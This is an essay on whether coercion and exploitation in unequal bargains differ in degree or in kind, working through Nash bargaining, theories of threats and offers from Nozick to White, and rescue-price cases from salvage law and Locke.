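# Coercion and exploitation in unequal bargains: differences of degree and of kind

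## Bargains, threats and the question of degree or kind

Coercion and exploitation are the two charges people most often bring against a bargain between unequal parties. To coerce someone, roughly, is to get her to agree by means of a threat. To exploit her is to take unfair advantage of her, which can happen without a threat and even in a deal that leaves her better off. Five cases show the range. A blackmailer demands money for keeping quiet about an affair. A labourer who owes his employer more than he can ever earn stays at work because he will go to jail if he leaves. A defeated state signs away a province while the victor's army stands in its capital. A borrower with no savings and no other lender takes a loan at a rate that will double her debt within a year. A company that sells the only product of its kind lets a customer accept its terms or go without.

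In all five cases, the weaker side agrees to terms that a party with better options would have refused. It is less clear whether the cases have anything else in common. One position is that they differ in degree, with the same wrong present in different amounts. Blackmail would be near the top of the scale and the take-it-or-leave-it contract near the bottom, and a harsh enough contract would be as bad as blackmail, for the same reason. The other position is that they differ in kind, because they are wrong for different reasons. The blackmailer would do wrong by what he threatens to do, and the lender, if she does wrong at all, by what she charges, so no interest rate would turn her loan into blackmail.

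### How bargaining power divides a gain

The economics of bargaining can describe precisely what the stronger party gets. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), the owner of an old television would sell it for anything above $50, and a buyer would pay anything up to $100. At a price of $75, each is $25 better off than with no sale. The *disagreement point* is what each party ends up with if they make no deal, and the *surplus* is the total gain from the deal over that point, here $50. A party's *bargaining power* is its ability to get good terms. It grows as the party's alternatives to the deal improve relative to the other party's, because a party with a good alternative can hold out for more.

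How much more? The mathematician Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out what two rational people should expect from a bargain if they are equally skilled and each knows what the other wants. He laid down conditions that the answer had to meet. No other available agreement should be better for both of them, two people in symmetrical positions should come out equal, and removing options that they would not have chosen anyway should make no difference. Only one agreement passes, the one at which the two gains, multiplied together, give the largest product. If the parties can settle up in money, and each extra dollar counts for as much as the last, the product is largest when the gains are equal (50 times 50 is 2,500, while 40 times 60 is only 2,400). So each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

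payoff = own disagreement payoff + ½ × (value of the deal − both disagreement payoffs)

Suppose that a boat owner and a fisher could earn 100 together in a season. Without a deal, the boat owner could rent out the boat for 40 and the fisher could make 20 from a garden. The surplus from a deal is therefore 40. They split it equally, so the boat owner ends with 60 and the fisher with 40. Now suppose that a storm ruins the garden before they bargain, leaving the fisher with nothing to fall back on. Alternatively, suppose that there is no storm, but the boat owner threatens to pay someone 10 to wreck the garden unless the fisher agrees to terms that favor the boat owner more.

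| Situation | Boat owner without a deal | Fisher without a deal | Surplus | Boat owner gets | Fisher gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary season | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Storm ruins the garden | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Boat owner threatens to wreck it | 30 | 0 | 70 | 65 | 35 |

The threat works although nobody carries it out, because it changes what would happen without a deal, and the parties divide the gain over that outcome. The boat owner's payoff is half the value of the deal plus half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, so a threat improves the threatener's terms whenever carrying it out would hurt the other party more than the threatener.

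Nash's first paper left out threats, since he assumed that neither person could affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to include them. As Kalai and Kalai (2011) describe the extended model in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, each party first chooses what it would do if talks failed, knowing that this choice will affect the agreement. The parties then bargain from the outcome that their choices would produce if they failed to agree.

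Their own example is a pair of hot-dog vendors in a beach town. There are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport, and one vendor makes $3 a customer while the other makes $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, split the customers and earn $300 and $100. If the less profitable vendor goes to the airport instead, they earn $680 between them. Equal gains of $140 give them $440 and $240, so the vendor at the beach pays the other $160 a day to stay away. The "threat" in this model is to sell hot dogs at the beach. Game theorists use the word for whatever a party would do without an agreement, wrongful or not, and a vendor who threatens to compete has little in common with a boat owner who threatens to wreck a garden.

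At the other extreme are threats that involve no productive deal. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money. She demands $1,000 for not pressing it. She could have demanded $4,750 under the equal-split formula, but the $10,500 "surplus" being split consists entirely of the losses they avoid if she doesn't press the button.

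The figures depend on some strong assumptions, one of which is that Bob believes Alice. Ellsberg pointed out in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he first gave in 1959, that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button loses Alice $500 and gets her nothing. Another assumption is that the parties are evenly matched in everything except their alternatives. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) proposes a model in which toughness always carries some risk that talks will break down, and the more risk-averse party gets the smaller share. A person who badly needs the deal may therefore do worse than the formula predicts.

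Even if we grant those assumptions, the formula is incomplete because it accounts for how far each disagreement payoff moves but not for who moved it. If wrecking the garden cost the boat owner nothing, the threat would produce the same 70-30 split as the storm. If it cost 10, the boat owner would do worse by threatening than by waiting for a storm. If the size of the shift measured the wrong, dealing with a storm victim on these terms would then be a greater wrong than threatening to ruin him, which few people would accept.

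The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection to using bargaining solutions as a standard of fairness. Its example is a traveller whose hotel room has been burgled and who must sell her phone at once to the only buyer she can find. The burglary lowers the price she will accept, and the bargaining solution takes that lower price as given. These objections don't refute the view that the five cases differ in degree, but they show that a defender of that view needs some measure other than the division of the surplus, such as how bad the weaker party's alternatives are or how much control the stronger party has over them.

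### Threat, offer, coercion, exploitation

In discussions of coercion, a *threat* is a proposal to make someone worse off unless she complies, and an *offer* is a proposal to make her better off if she does. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that both definitions require a *baseline*, the situation against which the proposal is judged to make its recipient better or worse off. "Work for me or I will wreck your garden" is a threat by almost any baseline. "Work for me and you will get 30", said by a boat owner to a fisher who has just lost his garden to a storm, looks like an offer, unless the boat owner already had a duty to help him. Theorists disagree about whether the baseline should be what would normally happen or what ought to happen.

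*Coercion* is getting someone to act by a threat that leaves her no *acceptable alternative*. An acceptable alternative is an option other than the deal that she could reasonably be expected to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes coercion as both a technique that one person uses on another and a kind of reason that the other person has for acting as she does. Writers usually hold that it reduces the victim's freedom and responsibility and is wrong unless something justifies it. Few think it is never justified, since every state coerces people into obeying the law. Coercion can also be physical, as when a guard drags someone into a cell, but in a bargain it works through the victim's own decision.

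*Exploitation* is taking unfair advantage of someone. It can harm the victim outright, as slavery does, but the puzzling cases are those where both sides gain and consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a worker who could barely live on $2 an hour and has no other job available, but whose labour is worth $10 an hour to an employer. At a wage of $3, the worker is better off than with no job. But the employer keeps $7 of the $8 surplus, which leaves the worker worse off than under a fair deal. Theories of exploitation differ over what a fair deal would be.

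Two legal doctrines address some of the same issues. *Duress* lets a party escape a contract that the other side induced by illegitimate pressure. Courts consider how the agreement was made, and they can set aside a contract made under duress even if its price was reasonable. *Unconscionability* allows a court to refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms imposed on a party in a weak position. Courts consider both the terms and the weakness that led the party to accept them, and no threat is required.

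### Three tests for a difference in kind

Two wrongs can have separate names, or fall under separate legal doctrines, and still differ only in degree. Lawyers, for example, distinguish petty theft from grand theft by the amount stolen. Three tests help to decide whether a difference is one of kind.

One way to test whether two wrongs differ in kind is to increase whatever seems to make one case wrong and see whether it ever becomes the other. After the storm, the boat owner could press for 80 or 95 of the 100. The deal would become more and more unfair, but the boat owner would still not have proposed to harm anybody. Conversely, a boat owner who threatened to wreck the garden to get a single unit would be making a real threat for a trivial gain. Since the unfairness of the terms and the presence of a threat vary independently, they look like separate features. Someone who believes in a single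 scale can reply that neither is fundamental, and that both matter only because they leave a person at another's mercy, which does come in degrees. Much of the dispute depends on whether that reply succeeds.

**A different effect on consent.** Consent given under coercion is often invalid. A patient who agrees to an operation because someone has threatened her has not authorised it. An underpaid worker, however, may know exactly what he is agreeing to and rightly prefer it to his alternatives, and many philosophers allow that he consents even though his employer exploits him. Hobbes held that promises extorted by fear are valid, at least where someone makes them to save his life and no sovereign forbids it, so on his view the validity of consent would distinguish coercion from exploitation in far fewer cases.

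The two fishers need different remedies. If a court cancels the contract the first fisher made after the storm, he drops from 30 to nothing. He needed the deal and was wronged, if at all, by its terms, so the useful remedy is a better price. The threatened fisher needs protection from the proposal itself. Once the law forbids the threat and the boat owner can no longer carry it out, the fisher can fall back on his garden and bargain his way back to 40.

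The consent and remedy tests are weaker than they look, because a threshold on a continuous scale can produce the same results. Blood alcohol varies continuously, for example, but driving becomes an offence only above the legal limit. Kiener gives a similar example involving coercion. A threat to break someone's windows unless she signs a contract wrongs her, but it may not be serious enough to invalidate her signature, since she might escape the threat in some other way or claim compensation afterwards. It would certainly not excuse her for killing someone on the threatener's orders. In Kiener's account, the legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan treats such differences as matters of degree. On her view, the conditions for coercion are the same in every context but more demanding in some than in others.

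Others think the conditions themselves change. Mitchell Berman argues that whether coercion succeeded matters to whether its victim is to blame for what she did, but not to whether the coercer wrongly interfered with her. Michael Garnett distinguishes coercion that wrongs a person from coercion that is merely bad for her, as when her circumstances leave her so few options that she must accept a dire offer.

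A threshold can matter a great deal morally even if the cases on either side differ only in quantity. It may decide whether someone is bound by a contract or to blame for a death. So when two bargains differ in their effect on consent, or call for different remedies, one may still just have more of the same feature, enough to cross a legal or moral threshold. To show a difference in kind, one has to identify the feature that makes each bargain wrong and show that no amount of one feature would add up to the other.

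## The slave and the drug supplier: how theories of coercion tell threats from offers

For coercion, the obvious candidate for that feature is the threat. Anyone who relies on it needs a way to tell threats from offers, and philosophers have spent more effort on this than on any other part of the subject. Most modern discussions start from *Coercion*, an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, P coerces Q into not doing something if and only if:

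1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do it.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to Q's doing it with some consequence that makes doing it less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do it.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make the consequence less likely.

These conditions fit an ordinary robbery. The robber wants to stop a passer-by from keeping her money and says he will shoot if she keeps it. She believes him and hands it over because she doesn't want to die. If she runs away instead, he has only tried to coerce her, since the fifth condition requires her to give in. If he knocks her down and takes the money, he hasn't coerced her in Nozick's sense either, because she made no choice.

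A sale can fit the third condition too. A bookseller also attaches an unwelcome consequence to the customer's keeping her money, namely that he will keep the book. Even "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To separate threats from offers, we can compare the branch of the proposal that the recipient likes less with the baseline. The passer-by's worse branch is to keep her money and get shot. Normally she could keep it and walk home, so the robber has threatened her. The customer's worse branch is to keep her money and have no book, which is how things stood before she entered the shop, so the bookseller has made her an offer.

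### Two cases in which the baselines disagree

Nozick described his baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean either what would normally happen or what morally should happen. We expect rain in November, and we also expect people to keep their promises, even people we predict will break them. Nozick constructed two cases in which the two differ.

In one case, an owner beats his slave every morning for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. Today he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. In the other case, a supplier who regularly sells drugs to an addict refuses the usual payment one day and says he will hand over the drugs only if the addict beats up a certain person.

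| Case | Judged by what would normally happen | Judged by what morally should happen | Baseline the recipient prefers | Nozick's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave | Offer: the owner would have beaten him anyway | Threat: nobody should beat him | Moral | Threat |
| Addict | Threat: he would have got the drugs for money | Offer: nobody should sell him the drugs | Normal | Threat |

When the two baselines diverge, Nozick says we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, and the addict would rather buy his drugs as usual. Measured against those baselines, both have received threats.

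Both verdicts seem right, but it isn't clear why the recipient's preference should decide the matter. Michael Gorr objected that if preferences count when the baselines diverge, they should also count when the baselines agree, and he made them decisive in every case. Workers would like wages for doing nothing, so on his view an employer who says he will fire a shirker is making a coercive threat. Customers would like free electricity, so a power company that says it will cut off those who don't pay is making one too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr accepted an even stranger result, that Smith is coercing Jones if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change it for a fee.

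### Frankfurt: being in someone's power

In a 1973 essay, Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as a baseline. If a merchant raises his prices, his customers are worse off than they normally would be, but he has only made them a poorer offer. *Coercion: Frankfurt*, a 2026 ethics course handout, reconstructs his alternative as comparing the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. The passer-by would keep both her money and her life without the robber, but the customer would have no goods to buy at any price without the merchant.

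By itself, this comparison would turn the drug supplier's proposal into an offer, because the addict would get no drugs from the supplier if he weren't involved. Frankfurt avoids that result by adding that refusing someone a benefit can amount to a threat when the proposer has her in his power. She must be unable to get the benefit readily from anyone else, she must need it to avoid a serious decline in her welfare, and he must demand something unfair or improper in return. A supplier who is the addict's only source and demands that the addict beat someone up in return meets all these conditions. A robber doesn't have his victim in his power if she owns magic boots that can carry her out of reach in a single step, so he makes at most an ineffective threat.

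Under these conditions, the boat owner could be threatening the fisher whose garden a storm has destroyed. If the owner has the only boat and the fisher will go hungry without work, a demand for 95 of the 100 they could earn together might be unfair enough to count as a threat, even though the owner has not proposed to damage anything. Frankfurt's account makes an unfair price, which people usually associate with exploitation, part of what a threat is.

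The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Frankfurt seems to abandon this analysis in the second, more influential part of his essay, which focuses on the victim's will. There, a threat coerces only if it arouses a desire too strong for the victim to control, so that she acts on it whether or not she thinks it reasonable. Someone with a pathological terror of bees is coerced if her terror makes her obey a person holding a bee, even though she knows that a sting is the lesser evil. But a calm passer-by who decides that her wallet isn't worth a beating has made a reasonable choice, and Frankfurt holds her responsible for it. An offer can also coerce if it moves someone through a desire that he cannot resist and does not want to act on. Frankfurt's example is a man who wishes he didn't care about fame but cannot turn it down.

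Two cases show the limits of this view. In one, a man on a hillside will start an avalanche if a traveller takes the left fork in the road. In the other, no one threatens the traveller, but he sees that the snow will come down if he goes left. He takes the right fork both times, out of the same desire to live, and Frankfurt finds no reason to call him less free in one case than in the other. This is plausible as a claim about freedom and responsibility, but the traveller is wronged only in the first case, and we can't explain that difference by looking at his will alone.

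### Wertheimer: wrongful proposals and reasonable choices

Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) became the standard work, is the most prominent defender of a moral baseline. He developed his account from American and other common-law decisions on contracts, plea bargains, searches and medical consent. On his view, a proposal coerces only if it passes two tests:

- **It is wrongful.** If the recipient refuses, the proposer will make her worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights.
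- **It leaves her no reasonable choice.** The pressure must be serious enough, given what the proposer demands, that she may give in to it.

The second test is needed because a threat can be wrongful but trivial. Its result also depends on what the threatener demands. In another of Kiener's examples, a man is not permitted to kill someone to avoid having his flowers trampled, but he is permitted to damage a car to avoid having his arm cut off.

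The slave's case passes both tests. The addict's case probably fails the first, since he has no right to buy drugs, and the supplier would then not have coerced him despite having enormous influence over him. That conclusion conflicts with Nozick's. Wertheimer allows the baseline to vary with what is at issue in a claim of coercion, so he may be able to reach Nozick's verdict. Anyone who reaches it that way has to explain why the normal baseline is right for addicts but wrong for slaves.

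The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes test Wertheimer's account on the case of a woman drowning at sea. Throwing her overboard would violate her rights. Suppose instead that a stranger finds her already in the water, could rescue her easily and without risk, and demands an exorbitant payment first. If she has a right to an easy rescue, he is threatening to violate it; if she doesn't, he is making an offer, though one she would be mad to refuse. Her desperation and the price are the same either way, so we can't use Wertheimer's account to judge whether the stranger coerced her until we have decided what strangers owe to people who are drowning.

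### Does the moral baseline assume what it should explain?

That dependence leads to a standard objection. Suppose we say that it was wrong to obtain a signature in a certain way because the other party used coercion, and that it was coercion because his proposal was wrongful. Unless we have some other account of why the proposal was wrongful, the explanation is circular. If we do have one, that account seems to explain the wrong already, and the word "coercion" adds nothing.

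The objection matters in practice because people often disagree about the rights in question. An employer might offer a poor wage to a worker with no land or savings. If coercion requires a violation of rights, we can't say whether the employer coerces the worker until we know whether the employer is entitled to control the jobs. Two people who disagree about property would then disagree about coercion, and neither could use coercion as an argument against the other. A strictly moral definition also implies that a police officer who legitimately orders someone to "drop the gun or I will shoot" isn't coercing them, although political philosophers ordinarily regard such an order as coercion and ask whether the state can justify it.

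The best reply is that there are two wrongs here, and the definition includes only one of them. In the slave's case, we assume that beating him would be wrong, and we want to explain why it is wrong to get him to work by proposing to beat him. These must be different wrongs, because if the slave does the task, the beating never takes place. The concept of coercion then explains how an act that nobody carries out can spoil an agreement. Niko Kolodny calls this the "inheritance" view, since the threat inherits its wrongness from the threatened act. Mitchell Berman defends a version of it. In Japa Pallikkathayil's related version, the coercer wrongs the victim because his proposal moves her only by including something she should have had the right to veto.

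The reply succeeds where we can judge the threatened act without first judging the bargain, as we can when the owner threatens to beat the slave. The reply is much less help when the threatened act is a refusal to hire, lend or sell. Whether it is wrong to refuse someone work except at a very low wage may be the same question as whether the wage is unfair, and if so, the definition is circular. The inheritance view also has difficulty with threats to do what one has a right to do, as in much blackmail. And it doesn't explain why saying "do this or I will hurt you" can be more objectionable than simply saying "I am going to hurt you".

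### Feinberg: measuring the pressure

Joel Feinberg tried to do without moral baselines altogether. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he was mainly interested in whether people freely consent to things that may harm them, so he looked for a way to compare how strongly different proposals press on a person's will. His measure of differential coercive pressure is a subtraction:

pressure = cost of the threatened outcome − cost of complying

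The costs are those that the recipient herself perceives. The following figures are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Proposal | Threatened outcome | Complying | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over your wallet or I will beat you | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| Sign over your house or I will beat you | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Kill someone or I will trample your flowers | 3 | 95 | −92 |
| Sleep with me and I will pay for your dying child's treatment | 100 | 60 | 40 |

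The negative figure means that the threat gives her too little reason to comply. Feinberg reaches the same judgement about the flowers as Wertheimer, but without asking what anyone is morally entitled to do.

The last row is Feinberg's own example of a coercive offer, which a lecherous millionaire makes to a mother who can't afford her child's treatment. The millionaire did not make the child ill and need not have had any control over the mother's situation. Feinberg still considers the offer coercive because it rearranges her options so that she must either comply or suffer something unacceptable. With these figures, the offer puts more pressure on her than the threat of a beating puts on the house owner.

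Feinberg doesn't need a baseline because he subtracts how bad one option is from how bad the other is, which cancels out whatever starting point we measure them from. The fisher who lost his garden in a storm gets 30 if he accepts the boat owner's terms and nothing if he refuses, a gap of 30. The fisher whose garden the boat owner threatens to wreck gets 35 if he accepts and nothing if he refuses, a gap of 35. They are under almost the same pressure, and the subtraction doesn't distinguish a loss caused by a storm from one the boat owner threatens to cause.

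The amount of pressure also doesn't measure how wrong the coercion is. A robber who takes a house applies less pressure than one who takes a wallet, because he demands more, but he plainly does something worse. Feinberg also discusses the total burden that a threat puts on its victim, which may be a better guide to how badly off the house owner is. Another difficulty is that the pressure depends on the recipient's own fears. Someone terrified of a pat on the back would be under severe coercive pressure if a person threatened to give him one.

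### Anderson: the coercer's power

Wertheimer and Feinberg both compare the victim's options with and without the proposal, or with each other. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, argues that this leaves out what makes coercion possible. Nozick requires little more of the coercer than that he make a threat and believe it will work. A man with a gun could meet these conditions, and so could a child with a water pistol that is obviously a toy. Only the victim's reaction separates the two cases in Nozick's account, which doesn't explain why victims react differently.

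In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), Anderson defines coercion as using a large difference in power to restrict what someone else can do. The model for this power is the power to kill, injure, shackle or confine her. Someone who has it can force her to do a particular thing by blocking nearly everything else she might do. On this account, imprisonment is a central case of coercion, though it falls outside Nozick's definition. So is a law against murder, even if everyone who obeys it would have done so without a penalty. We also don't need to compare the slave's mornings to see that he is coerced, because an owner who can beat and confine a man at will is coercing him before making any proposal.

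An obvious objection is that a robber with a convincing imitation gun surely coerces the people who hand over their money, even though he has no power to shoot them. Anderson replies that this bluffer is a kind of free rider. His victims believe him because other robbers have shot people who refused, and if too many robbers carried imitation guns, people would stop paying.

Anderson's most useful case for comparing coercion with exploitation is a person trapped in a deep hole, whose only possible rescuer can make him do almost anything. According to Anderson, it makes a big difference whether the rescuer happened upon someone who had fallen in through foolishness or bad luck, or dug the hole and pushed him in. The passing rescuer may act badly by exploiting the other's predicament. But someone who builds up the power to stop others and then uses it to put them in holes is a coercer, and a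 more pressing danger to society. This explains the difference between the two fishers that Feinberg's subtraction does not capture.

The same consideration makes the addict hard to classify. Anderson excludes cases where the weaker party is to blame for her weakness, so whether the supplier coerces the addict may depend on how the addiction began. Finding someone at fault looks like a moral judgement, and Anderson accepts that some cases require one, though he denies that coercion is moral by definition. Fault also probably should not matter so much. Someone who fell into the hole through his own stupidity has just as much reason to sign away his house as someone the rescuer pushed in.

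Joan McGregor would say that both were coerced. On her account, superior bargaining power is enough for coercion if the weaker party depends on the stronger one (for example, because she has nobody else to deal with), the stronger one can influence whether she suffers some serious evil, and he chooses to take advantage of this. It doesn't matter how he got the power. David Zimmerman's position is between hers and Anderson's. He calls an offer coercive when the person making it is actively keeping the recipient from something better.

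### White: making the victim responsible

A lover tells a partner who is about to leave, "If you go, I will hurt myself." The threat seems wrong even though he has no great power over her and hurting himself may not violate any right of hers. Grant Lamond thinks the distinctive wrong of a threat is that the threatener proposes to do something precisely because the recipient doesn't want it. But people sometimes set out to disadvantage each other without needing any special justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's counterexample is a person who arranges for a social rival to sit between two bores at a dinner party.

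Stephen White (2017) offers a different explanation. By making his threat conditional, the lover has made his partner responsible for whether he carries it out. She could previously decide whether to leave on the merits of the relationship, but if she leaves now, she also has to answer for what he does to himself, which she shouldn't have to do. The slave is in a similar position. The owner is responsible for not beating him, and the proposal shifts that responsibility to the slave, as if he would have himself to blame for the beating if he refused the task.

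White's account therefore covers threats to do what is wrong and threats to do what is otherwise permissible, and it explains why the "if" makes matters worse. But it has to distinguish unfair burdens from fair ones, since a bookseller makes his customer responsible for whether she gets the book, and nobody objects. White therefore still needs a moral premise, though a different one from Wertheimer's. He has to show that the recipient shouldn't be held responsible for the threatened act, whether or not the act is wrong.

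### What follows for degree and kind

Feinberg and McGregor give the most support to the idea of a single scale, because pressure and bargaining power both vary by degree. Threats and offers can both produce strong pressure, so a loan to a desperate borrower could be more coercive than a feeble attempt at blackmail. Frankfurt's two analyses have different implications. If an unfair price helps to turn a refusal into a threat, exploitation can become coercion as the price rises. If coercion requires an irresistible desire, there is a sharp line, but it lies between states of the victim's mind, so the same threat may coerce one person but not another.

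On Wertheimer's account, coercion requires a wrongful proposal that leaves the victim no reasonable choice, and the amount of pressure matters only to the second condition. No interest rate would make a loan coercive unless the borrower had a right to better terms. If she did have that right, even a modest overcharge could count as a wrongful proposal. Nozick also treats threats and offers as different in kind, but which one a proposal is depends on the baseline, so the same words from the same drug supplier can be a threat to a regular customer and an offer to a stranger.

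Anderson's view includes both a difference of degree and a difference of kind. The power to restrict people comes in degrees, from shackles down to exclusion from banking and credit, which he suggests could severely limit what a person is able to do. But whether the stronger party built up that power or merely came across someone weak is a difference of kind, and it doesn't depend on how weak the other person is. For White, an unfair burden of responsibility can be heavier or lighter, but a deal may impose no such burden, however little the weaker party gets from it. If a boat owner comes across a fisher ruined by a storm and offers him 5 of the 100, the owner has not coerced him on Anderson's account, or on Wertheimer's unless the fisher was entitled to more. If the offer is still wrong, it must be because of the price or because the owner used the fisher's need to get that price.

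## The tug and the ships in distress: how theories of exploitation judge a rescue price

Rescue at sea raises the same problem as the fisher's ruined garden, and judges have had to set a price for it. In a 1903 English case about two ships in danger, the *Port Caledonia* and the *Anna*, the master of a tug had refused to help with a rope unless he got £1,000, and the court cut the price. Lord Denning cited the case in *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974), in the England and Wales Court of Appeal, as an application of a rule from 1881. Under that rule, courts enforce a salvage agreement (a contract to save a ship or its cargo) unless it is manifestly unfair and unjust. If it is, they disregard it and decide what is fair by considering what reasonable people in the parties' positions would have done.

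An older case shows how much a court can cut an agreed price. In 1876 a ship carrying 550 pilgrims to Jeddah hit a rock in the Red Sea, and the pilgrims took refuge on nearby rocks, which they reached by lifeboat. The captain of a ship that answered the distress signal refused to take them to Jeddah for less than £4,000. The pilgrims' captain agreed but refused to pay once everyone was safe. The Court of Appeal awarded £1,800.

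The tug master did not cause the danger, and both sides were better off with the deal than without it. Denning objected to the £1,000 charge because of "inequality of bargaining power", which he thought could justify relief without proof of any wrongdoing. The other two judges in *Bundy* relied on a narrower doctrine about abuse of trust. Denning also said that the common law would not help a homeless man who agrees to a high rent just to get a roof over his head, so a difference in power can't by itself explain why the shipowner gets his money back and the tenant doesn't.

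### Locke's anchor

John Locke discussed almost the same case in his 1661 tract *Venditio*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke thought that if anchors typically sell for £100, a seller acts unjustly if he charges the captain of a distressed ship £5,000 for one because the captain will have to pay it.

Locke thought a merchant could charge more for corn in Dunkirk, during a near famine, than in Ostend, where conditions were normal, provided the buyers could afford it. If the merchant sold cheaply in Dunkirk, speculators would buy the corn and resell it at the higher price, leaving the townspeople no better off. Merchants also need high prices in good markets to cover their losses in bad ones, or they would soon stop trading. Locke therefore held that the just price is the market price at the place of sale, and that it is unjust to charge one buyer more because of his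 particular distress. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas held a similar view, and condemned sellers who used fraud or a temporary monopoly to charge more than the market price.

It is hard to see why Locke's rule requires the distress to be particular to one buyer. A family in Dunkirk pays more because it is hungry, just as the captain pays more because he is sinking. The main difference is that the family's neighbours are hungry too. The rule also needs a going rate, and there may not be one for a tow in a gale. If every ship in trouble at that harbour had always paid £1,000, that would be the going rate.

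In Locke's view, an overcharge remains only an overcharge, however large it is. Aquinas brought overcharging and coercion closer together when he discussed loans. He worried that necessity drives people to borrow, so their consent to the interest is not fully voluntary.

### Dividing what the rescue saves

We can apply a theory that requires an equal division of the surplus without knowing a going rate. Suppose a ship and its cargo are worth £20,000, both will sink without a tow, and the tow costs the tug £50. Any realistic figures would give a similar result.

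| Price of the tow | Tug's gain | Shipowner's gain | Tug's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | £150 | £19,800 | under 1% |
| £1,000 | £950 | £19,000 | about 5% |
| £10,025 | £9,975 | £9,975 | 50% |

Dividing the surplus equally would require the tug master to charge ten times what he demanded. If exploiting someone means taking the larger share of the surplus, the shipowner exploited the tug master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a lost hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water in the desert. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the surplus. The more the buyer stands to lose, the larger the surplus and the smaller the seller's share at any given price, so this standard is most lenient towards sellers when buyers are most desperate.

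A defender of the equal split could measure the gains from a different baseline. If the shipowner was entitled to a rescue at cost, saving the ship gives him only what he was due, and the tug master has taken £950 from him. But the price would then be wrong because it violated that entitlement, not because it divided the surplus unequally.

Exploitation in this sense comes in degrees but never becomes coercion because, as with the two fishers, the calculation does not depend on who caused the danger.

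### A harbour full of tugs

Alan Wertheimer, whose theory of coercion requires a wrongful proposal, developed a separate theory of exploitation in a 1996 book. He compares the price with what the same thing would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side can take special unfair advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. If several tugs in the harbour were free to undercut one another, no shipowner would pay £1,000 for a job that another tug would do for £200.

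This explains why the shipowner's enormous gain is irrelevant. People who buy water in ordinary shops also pay far less than their lives are worth, because competition keeps the price near the seller's costs. The competitive price also provides the going rate that Locke's rule lacks. Wertheimer cautions that even if such a price is not exploitative, it may not be just, all things considered.

The costs should include more than one evening's work. The owner of a tug that waits all winter for three or four storms has to cover the whole winter's costs from those few days. If courts allowed only for coal and wages, fewer owners would station tugs in the harbour. Locke's argument about merchants applies here too, and is a reason to let a rescuer keep a generous fee.

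Wertheimer also has to say which pressures the imaginary market excludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who will pay more for a sandwich because she forgot her lunch. She has no complaint about the higher price. She would have more reason to complain if somebody had stolen her lunch, and more still if she were starving. Unequal information is not always unfair either, since universities charge students for knowledge they lack. If the market excludes only *undue* pressure, we need to know which pressures are unjust before we can work out the market price.

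On Wertheimer's theories, raising the price from £1,000 to £5,000 makes the deal more exploitative but doesn't make the proposal a threat. The proposal would be a threat if there were a duty to rescue the sailors, as there is with the woman drowning at sea, and then even a demand for £100 could coerce them. The same bargain can be both exploitative and coercive, but for different reasons.

### When someone has cut the cable

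The political philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation depends on how the weaker party became weak. It occurs when one party gains more from a deal, and the other less, than they would have without some earlier injustice. If the gale alone dragged the ship from its anchorage, the tug master does not exploit the shipowner by charging £1,000, or even £10,000. But if a stranger cut the anchor cable the night before, the tug master may exploit the shipowner even though the master had nothing to do with the damage.

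Ferguson (2013), in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, combined this idea with bargaining theory. On his account, a deal is exploitative only if an uncorrected violation of property rights has worsened the victim's disagreement point, so that the deal serves her less well and the exploiter better than it otherwise would. If both have suffered such violations, the exploiter is the one whose bargaining power they reduced less. This addresses the complaint that bargaining formulas take the disagreement point as given. If a vandal had ruined the fisher's garden, and he therefore got 30 from the boat owner instead of 40, the missing 10 would be a sign of exploitation. If a storm had ruined it, the same deal would not be exploitative.

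In later work discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ferguson also requires the exploiter to believe that his gain wrongs the other party, or to be negligent in not believing it. He argues that unfair transactions are so common that the next thing any of us buys will probably have an unfair price, though we often can't tell whom it favours. If unfairness were enough for exploitation, we would be accusing people of it without knowing which of them to blame. Denning's principle required neither belief nor negligence, and covered people who are "unconscious of the distress" they cause. The difference may reflect their purposes, since a court can correct a price without blaming anyone.

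The philosopher Matt Zwolinski offers a counterexample to theories that base exploitation on past injustice. A woman is stranded in the desert because of her own poor planning, and a man demands everything she owns in return for rescuing her. No one treated her unjustly before he arrived, but his terms still seem exploitative. Past injustice doesn't seem to be enough for exploitation either. If an arsonist burns down someone's house and a builder charges the usual price to rebuild it, the builder profits from the crime without exploiting its victim.

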